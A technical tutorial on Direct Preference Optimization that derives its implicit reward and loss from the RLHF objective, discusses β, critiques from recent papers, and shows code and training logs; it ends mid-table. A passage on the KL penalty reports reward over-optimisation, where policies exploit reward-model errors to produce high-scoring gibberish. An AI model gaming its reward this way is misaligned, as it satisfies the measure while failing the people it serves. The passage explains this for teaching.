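# Direct Preference Optimization: the implicit reward and the default β of 0.1

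## What DPO starts from: preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. DPO's main setting is the coefficient β, which users commonly leave at 0.1. Both β and the loss it appears in come from the RLHF objective, so this section explains RLHF first.

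### Log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Multiplying hundreds of numbers below 1 gives something unmanageably small, so researchers take logarithms and the product becomes a sum:

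log π(y|x) = log π(y_1|x) + log π(y_2|x, y_1) + … + log π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Here T is the number of tokens and π is the model, which the literature calls a "policy", a reinforcement learning term for any rule that picks the next action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 nats, so a response of 100 such tokens has a log-probability of about −69 nats, or a probability of roughly 10^−30. The total falls as the response gets longer (200 such tokens total about −139 nats), so a low value doesn't mean the response is bad. Comparing two models on the same response is more informative. If one model's log-probability is 1 nat higher, that model is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the response. If it is 10 nats higher, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce it.

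A pretrained language model continues text in the style of the web pages it was trained on. The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the log-probability of those responses, token by token. For the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The resulting model answers requests reasonably well, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, in DPO.

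*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that training by imitation doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones, because the data doesn't mark any response as better than another.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the chosen one (y_w, for "winning") and the rejected one (y_l, for "losing"). A person, or sometimes another model, makes the choice.

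Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labellers rate responses from 1 to 10 instead of comparing them. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted over a training run as labellers got used to the changing model. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, and ranking several responses yields many comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

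But the votes are noisy. In that project, two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons got only one vote. So a pair's label is better treated as one sample from a distribution of opinions than as a fact about the two responses.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such votes to numbers. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that only the difference between two rewards decides how often people prefer one response to the other:

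p(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% preference, and a reward difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 0.5 gives odds of e^0.5, about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% preference. For a rough sense of scale, if every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement between two labellers would mean that each picks the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.65.

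Adding 5 to the reward of both responses doesn't change the preference probability in this formula. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward, and the DPO derivation depends on this freedom. The model also assumes that all labellers share a single reward. A 60% preference could come from labellers who all find the two responses nearly equal, or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences, and Bradley–Terry assigns the same small reward difference in both cases.

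### Three stages of training

By 2023 RLHF had settled into a standard form, which Rafailov and colleagues trace to Ziegler and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage.

The second stage fits a reward model to the comparisons. Researchers typically take the supervised model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

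where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. This is the Bradley–Terry formula turned into a loss. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2.2 ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.1; if it puts the rejected response 2.2 ahead, the loss is about 2.3. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such models carry over to new people. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training set 72.4% of the time and those of labellers held out of it 69.6% of the time. That sounds poor until one recalls that labellers agree with each other at about the same rate.

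In the third stage, the policy generates responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the labellers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how much each update can change it. PPO also uses another network, the value function or critic, to estimate the expected score, and bases the update on whether a response scored above or below that estimate. This stage uses reinforcement learning because a response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so the reward can't be differentiated directly through the sampling step. It needs prompts but no new human labels. InstructGPT's third stage used 256,000 sampled responses to about 31,000 prompts.

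### The objective and its penalty

PPO does not maximise the reward alone. The objective is

maximise E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_θ is the policy in training and E is an average over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy itself generates. The first term is thus the average reward of the policy's own output.

The second term penalizes distance from the reference policy. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each 50% while the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

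β sets the price of that distance, in units of reward per nat. Say the favoured response in the example has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. Moving from 50–50 to 90–10 then raises the average reward by 0.8. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04 and the move is well worth making. With β = 5 it is 1.84, and the policy does better under the objective by staying where it was. A larger β in this objective means staying closer to the reference.

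A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with reward scores rescaled to a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 and Ouyang and colleagues 0.02, and both groups describe shifting the average score to zero but not rescaling the spread. Comparing the four values therefore does not show which penalty was stricter. The value of β also does not determine how far the policy ends up from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, such as 10 nats for writing cheerful continuations.

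The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and an optimiser will exploit its errors. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a simple reward, a classifier that scored text for positive sentiment. Without the penalty, the policy reached an average score equivalent to 99.97% positive while producing strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly". Rewarding the policy for varied output instead gave different gibberish with the same score. Penalising divergence from a model of natural language kept the text readable.

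Stiennon and colleagues found a subtler version with a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained policies at different values of β and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model's predictions stopped matching the labellers' preferences, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with them. At a KL divergence of 250, the policy gave posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend nearly the same garbled complaint, ending in a plea for help. This is called over-optimisation, and it is the strongest practical reason for the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

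The KL penalty does not repair all the damage from fine-tuning. InstructGPT's PPO stage lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues tried to restore them by raising β. The reward fell significantly, and scores on two reading comprehension benchmarks never fully recovered. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates worked better.

### What made the pipeline costly

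A PPO run of this kind involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues, in their summarisation work, used the same size for the policy, the reward model and the value function, and the reinforcement learning stage for a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. The policy also has to generate fresh responses throughout training, which supervised fine-tuning does not require.

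Compute alone probably does not explain the pipeline's reputation. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). The reinforcement learning stage took 60, about twelve times as much, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning therefore added little for a company that had already done the pretraining, but it would have been most of the compute for a university group starting from a downloaded model.

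Getting all the parts to work together was harder. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion for every size of policy. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open replications of the pipeline, and most models described as "aligned" had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Some of this work has since become easier. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer reinforcement learning methods, such as RLOO and GRPO, that don't need a value function. Collecting human judgements is a separate burden. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of labeller hours for their comparisons, and a method that learns from preference pairs still needs someone or something to label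 them.

DPO keeps the supervised model and the preference pairs but replaces the separate reward model and the PPO stage with a single classification loss on those pairs. This works because the KL-penalised objective has a closed-form solution, so the loss can use β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference in place of the reward.

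## How the DPO loss and its implicit reward are derived

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximises in RLHF and ends with a loss that needs only preference pairs, the policy and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues first solve the objective for the best policy under a given reward. They then rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### The best policy for a given reward

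For one prompt x and any reward function r, the objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over responses y sampled from π. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, so the two terms merge:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

minimise E[ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

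Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The denominator isn't a probability distribution, though, because its values don't sum to 1 over all responses. Their sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

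and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the problem is now

minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward, but not on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The best policy therefore gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

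Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

### From the formula to the loss

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This holds for any reward, including the unknown reward r* that the Bradley–Terry model places behind people's choices. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

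r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The sigmoid of the right-hand side is the probability that people prefer y_w, and it no longer involves the intractable sum. The optimal policy π* is still unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and adjusts θ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, which means minimising

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

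where E now averages over the pairs in the dataset. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with the reward network replaced by

r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

which is the implicit reward. The logarithm in it is the response's log-ratio. The chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's is the log-ratio gap, Δ, and βΔ, the quantity inside the sigmoid, is the reward margin.

DPO therefore still fits a reward model to comparisons, but it writes the reward in a form whose optimal policy is π_θ itself, so it needs no reinforcement learning stage. The cancellation also works under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

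### A case with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 0.1. The second and third columns below are given, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.077 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 0.123 |

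The fourth column sums to Z = 2.154, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives π*. Every implicit reward in the last column is lower than the true reward by β log Z, or 0.077. The differences between responses are unchanged, so C is still 0.2 above A and 0.1 above B.

β log Z also has a meaning of its own. The reference policy earns an average reward of 0.05 here and pays no penalty. The optimal policy earns 0.106 and pays 0.030 for a divergence of 0.297 nats, which leaves 0.077. In general, β log Z(x) is the highest value that the objective can reach on a prompt.

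The rewards in the table are small because dividing by β = 0.1 multiplies them by ten in the exponent. A reward difference of 0.2 means people prefer C to A only 55% of the time, but it multiplies the odds of C against A by e^2, or 7.4. A 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2, which would multiply the odds by e^22, about 3.6 billion.

In the table, C has the highest reward, but the optimal policy produces B more often because the reference policy favoured B three to one.

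### Equivalent rewards

Comparisons can't determine the zero point of a reward, so Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f. The difference can vary between prompts, but it must be the same for all responses to one prompt. All the rewards equivalent to one another form an equivalence class.

Lemma 1 of the DPO paper is that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities. Lemma 2 is that they also have the same optimal policy, so the ambiguity does not matter for training. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies each π_ref exp(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels in π*. In the example, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies the fourth column by e^50 and leaves π* unchanged.

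By Theorem 1, restricting the reward to the form β log(π/π_ref) loses no flexibility, because every class of rewards contains one of that form. This holds if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a probability above zero. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r gives β log(π*/π_ref), which is in the same class as r because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

Each class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains just one reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If two such rewards, with policies π and π′, differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. DPO picks the reward in each class for which the partition function Z(x) is 1.

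This choice sets a separate zero point for each prompt, so implicit rewards can only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities and true rewards of 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Its implicit rewards are again −0.077, 0.023 and 0.123, although all its responses are far better. The zero point also depends on the reference policy. If the true rewards stay at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 but the reference policy gives C 98% and the others 1% each, C's implicit reward falls from 0.123 to 0.0015 because its probability can barely rise.

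### When preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry

The algebra is sound, but it requires people's preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model to give every response some probability, the policy class (the set of distributions the network can represent) to contain π*, and the data to cover enough responses to determine the policy.

Bradley–Terry can fail even when people rank responses consistently. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, and B to C 73% of the time. Under the model, they must then prefer A to C with a log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 73% of the time, no rewards fit all three percentages. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

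Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of failure in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Reward differences around a triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A) must sum to zero, whereas the true log-odds in the example sum to 1. Their "triangle-curl" is the average square of this log-odds sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. They prove that when it isn't zero, and the true and predicted preference probabilities both stay away from 0 and 1, the loss has a floor that a larger network cannot lower.

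DPO still has a unique optimum in such cases. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves this for general preferences, although the optimum usually has no closed form. But the optimum is a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If nearly all the comparisons above were between A and C, the fit would match that 73% and miss the others. This is a weak argument for going back to RLHF, since a reward model that assigns one number to each response has the same limitation.

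### A disputed condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation also assumes, without stating it, that the optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Responses B and C in the table violate this condition, because people prefer C but π* gives B the higher probability. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever this happens.

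That conclusion seems too strong. The table recovers the correct reward difference between B and C even though π* favours B, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution into Bradley–Terry is valid either way. They attribute the divergence to DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the margin on a labelled pair grows, so it has no finite optimum. This is true of a pair that always gets the same label, but if labels vary as Bradley–Terry predicts, with C winning 52.5% of its comparisons with B, the loss has a finite optimum, which is π*. Deterministic labels also cause this problem for pairs that meet the condition, so the condition isn't what makes the two methods differ.

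The 45.5% does show that the rejected response can remain more likely than the chosen one at DPO's optimum. The same is true of RLHF's optimum. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but only compared with their relative probability under the reference. The quality of the reference also matters in practice. When Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, was only 15–17%. Their variant, which adds a margin to the loss, reached 24–28% from the same references.

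### Responses that the data doesn't cover

A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the reference model formally satisfies the condition in Theorem 1. But a response can be so improbable that it never appears in the data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with three responses where the reference covers only two. In a version with numbers, the reference gives y_1 and y_2 50% each and y_3 zero, the two covered responses have equal rewards, and β is 0.1, so the optimal policy is the reference itself. If the implicit reward of both covered responses is too low by 0.01, their log-ratios are −0.1, their probabilities fall to about 45% each, and the remaining 9.5% goes to y_3. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, but the DPO loss is the same as at the optimum because the margin between y_1 and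 y_2 hasn't changed.

RLHF is less exposed to this because it samples from the policy during training and measures the KL penalty on those samples. Song and colleagues prove that if a reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, whereas DPO has no such bound. DPO needs "global coverage", meaning that the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference stays below a fixed limit for every response and every policy under consideration. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

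They also tested a remedy, a variant of DPO that adds a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the final divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. Ordinary DPO evidently allows some harmful drift, even though β is supposed to represent a KL penalty.

### Is DPO a misspecified estimator?

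Rafailov and colleagues derive π* for a "general non-parametric policy class", in which the probability of every response can vary freely. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so it may be unable to represent π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the policy DPO produces in that case. In statistics, an estimator is misspecified when the set of models being fitted does not include the true one.

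They show that DPO then picks the closest available implicit reward. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities for each pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. If the true reward is available, the weights don't matter and DPO finds the RLHF solution. Otherwise, the weights can determine which reward DPO picks.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ, which gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. This policy can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose almost all the data compares the first response with the third. The first is better, so DPO increases θ. With β = 2, it ends near θ = 0.5, where the probability of the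 best response has fallen from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 1 to 0.88. RLHF with the correct reward would have decreased θ, as would DPO if most of the comparisons had been between the first two responses.

The example refutes the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent for every policy class. More data, a better optimiser or better coverage would not help, since it already assumes unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, a perfectly minimised loss, and a reference that gives each response a probability of one third. The example is much weaker evidence about how often a large model goes wrong, because one parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction. The paper's wider analysis of the geometry also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, and a β of 0.1 may well be too small for that analysis to apply.

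Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds a free variable to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these variables towards reward changes that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 47% and AuxDPO at 52%. These gains don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy, because extra variables for each response could also absorb noisy labels.

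The best counterargument is that RLHF can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and exact optimisation. The two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent π*. If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model falls short, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better. If both fall short, either method can perform better.

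Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model fit this pattern, although they used an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

Even so, they expect the policy to do worse in practice. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy generates token by token, so at each step it must also capture how well the reference model is likely to continue from there. That function is more complicated and can take more data to learn. In a constructed two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only as d/n. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward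 models also outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

β enters the data requirement too. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds DPO's shortfall when the true reward is representable. One term in the bound grows with the number of policy parameters divided by βn, so reducing β from 1 to 0.1 takes ten times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. Another term grows with β, so the bound doesn't favour making β as large as possible.

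## Computing the loss and the implicit reward for one preference pair

For each preference pair, DPO training starts with four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The calculation then involves subtraction, multiplication by β and a log-sigmoid.

### The training procedure

The first step is to collect preference pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt and people pick the better one. For one experiment, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and used a sentiment classifier to pick the better one in each of the six possible pairs. Most users start from an existing dataset instead. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000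 prompts with four responses each, generated by various models and scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring response was used as the chosen one, and one of the other three was picked at random as the rejected one.

The second step is to choose the reference model. If the supervised model that generated the responses is available, it becomes the reference, and the policy starts as a copy of it. If it isn't, as often happens with a borrowed dataset, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone and use the result as the reference. They did this with Pythia-2.8B for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, whose responses came from an unknown model. This fine-tuning brings the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the TRL training library, the trainer uses the policy's initial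 state as the reference if the user doesn't name one. Someone who starts from a raw pretrained model and names no reference therefore measures every log-ratio against that raw model.

Skipping supervised fine-tuning can hurt performance. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to the pretrained Mistral 7B, it scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 6.64, and adding one epoch (a full pass through the data) of DPO gave 7.00. The model without supervised fine-tuning had trouble following the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses, in place of DPO, lowered the score from 6.64 to 6.19, so the gain from DPO didn't come merely from exposure to good responses.

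The third step is to compute the four log-probabilities. The program sums over only the response tokens, leaving out the prompt and any padding. Including the prompt by mistake would shift the logged rewards but leave the loss unchanged, because both responses share the prompt and its log-probability cancels in the margin. Truncation matters more because TRL, by default, cuts each sequence of prompt and response after 1,024 tokens, so the end of a long response has no effect on training.

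The reference model never changes, so its two log-probabilities for each pair in the dataset can be computed once and stored. Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this halves peak memory use.

The last three steps are to form the margin, compute the loss and update the policy. The update needs a low learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues used 10^−6 with batches of 64 pairs. Tunstall and colleagues used 5 × 10^−7 with batches of 32, one-fortieth of the rate they used for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert says the surprisingly low learning rate was one of the things people had to work out before DPO caught on in the autumn of 2023.

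### The loss in code

The PyTorch function in the DPO paper is only a few lines long. Its inputs are the policy's log-probabilities for a batch of responses, the reference's log-probabilities for the same responses, two lists of positions that mark the chosen and rejected ones, and β. It returns a loss for each pair and an implicit reward for each response. For a single pair, the same calculation is:

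```python
def one_pair(pol_w, pol_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta=0.1):
    r_w = beta * (pol_w - ref_w)   # reward of the chosen response
    r_l = beta * (pol_l - ref_l)   # reward of the rejected response
    loss = -F.logsigmoid(r_w - r_l)
    return loss, r_w.detach(), r_l.detach()
```

`F.logsigmoid` computes log σ in one operation, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero when the margin is very negative. `detach` excludes the returned rewards from the gradient calculation, since they are used only for logging.

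The paper's function subtracts in a different order. For each model, it subtracts the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen one's, and then it subtracts the reference's result from the policy's. The margin is the same, but the variable names can mislead. `pi_logratios` holds the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the policy, whereas the log-ratio in the implicit reward compares the policy with the reference on one response.

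### Two worked pairs

This example uses two preference pairs with β = 0.1. The log-probabilities are made up but realistic in size for responses of a few hundred tokens.

| Response | log π_θ | log π_ref | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, chosen | −118 | −120 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Pair 1, rejected | −160 | −150 | −10 | −1.0 |
| Pair 2, chosen | −125 | −120 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Pair 2, rejected | −170 | −150 | −20 | −2.0 |

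In the first pair, the log-ratio gap is 12 nats and the reward margin is 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2. The sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.769, so the implicit reward predicts that people prefer the chosen response 77% of the time. The loss is −log 0.769, or 0.263.

In the second pair, the gap is 15 nats, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. This is the better result by DPO's measure, although the policy is about 150 times less likely than the reference to write the chosen response. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, and the rejected response's log-ratio fell further.

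Changing β changes the loss even if the policy stays the same. At β = 0.01, the first pair has a margin of 0.12 and a loss of 0.635, only slightly below the 0.693 (log 2) of an untrained policy, whose log-ratios are all zero. At β = 0.5, the margin is 6 and the loss is 0.0025. Losses from runs with different β are therefore not comparable. For a fixed policy, β doesn't affect the sign of the margin, so it doesn't affect the share of pairs ranked correctly.

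### The gradient and its weight

To see what an update does, write u for the reward margin. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). The reference is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u. For one pair this gives

∇L = −β · σ(r_l − r_w) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. (Both can still fall, because all responses share the same parameters.) β also multiplies the whole gradient.

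The factor σ(r_l − r_w) weights each pair by the probability, according to the current implicit reward, that people would prefer the rejected response. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The first worked pair has a weight of 0.23 and the second 0.18. If the first pair's log-ratios were swapped, its weight would be 0.77. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the largest updates, and pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin get almost none.

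A wrong label raises the weight just as a real mistake by the policy does. If a labeller chose the wrong response by accident and the policy ranks the two responses sensibly, the pair still gets a weight above 0.5, and training keeps pushing the policy toward the wrong ranking until the policy adopts that ranking. The weight also doesn't account for how much better the chosen response is. Lambert lists this among DPO's weaknesses, since a narrow preference and a clear one enter the loss in the same way.

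The third version of the DPO paper has an error in Appendix A.4. The derivation there starts from a loss with the two responses swapped and arrives at a weight of σ(r_w − r_l), which would give the largest updates to pairs that are already in the right order. The main text has the correct weight, which Lambert also derives and a numerical check confirms. Raising the chosen log-ratio in the first worked pair by 0.01 nats lowers the loss by 0.00023, which is 0.01 × β × 0.23. With the appendix's weight, the drop would be 0.00077. The Zephyr paper has a smaller misprint, which omits a logarithm from the reward formula, but its loss is correct.

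Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which doesn't use the weight. It raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient on the second term. They included it in the film-review experiment but dropped it for summarisation and dialogue because its responses were mostly meaningless. One of the two summaries they print, of a post about a date who didn't reply to messages, begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" over a hundred times.

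Their explanation is that nothing limits how far the method pushes down the rejected response. A log-probability has no lower bound, so pushing it down further always lowers the loss, and the model gets worse at ordinary text too. In DPO, the weight on this push shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6.

If the coefficient in unlikelihood training is 1, its update differs from DPO's only in the weight and the constant β. Two printed samples can't show how often unlikelihood training fails this badly, but they make it plausible that the weight is essential. The reference policy appears in DPO's gradient only inside the weight, so the weight is also the only means by which the reference restrains the policy during DPO training.

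### Reading a training log

TRL logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses (`rewards/chosen`) and of the rejected ones (`rewards/rejected`), the average difference between them (`rewards/margins`), and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward (`rewards/accuracies`). Before the first update, both rewards and the margin should be zero and the loss should be 0.693. By default, TRL switches off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the policy and the reference would give different log-probabilities even before training.

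Implicit rewards are small early in training. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, whose example command sets β to 0.1, includes a sample log from step 50 that shows a loss of 0.684, an accuracy of 57%, a chosen reward of 0.054 and a rejected reward of 0.032. Both rewards are positive, so on average the policy has made both kinds of response slightly more likely.

The same log lists a margin of 0.0021, but the difference between the two rewards is 0.0215, about ten times as much. The program seems to have multiplied by β twice. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. That minimum is 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.682 for 0.0215, so the logged loss of 0.684 is compatible only with the larger margin. Subtracting the two rewards by hand is a quick way to catch such errors.

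A longer log is available for *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.083*, which a Hugging Face user trained with Zephyr's learning rate, batch size and three epochs, but with β = 0.083. Every column except the training loss was computed on held-out pairs.

| Step | Epoch | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.622 | 0.604 | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.23 | 71.3% |
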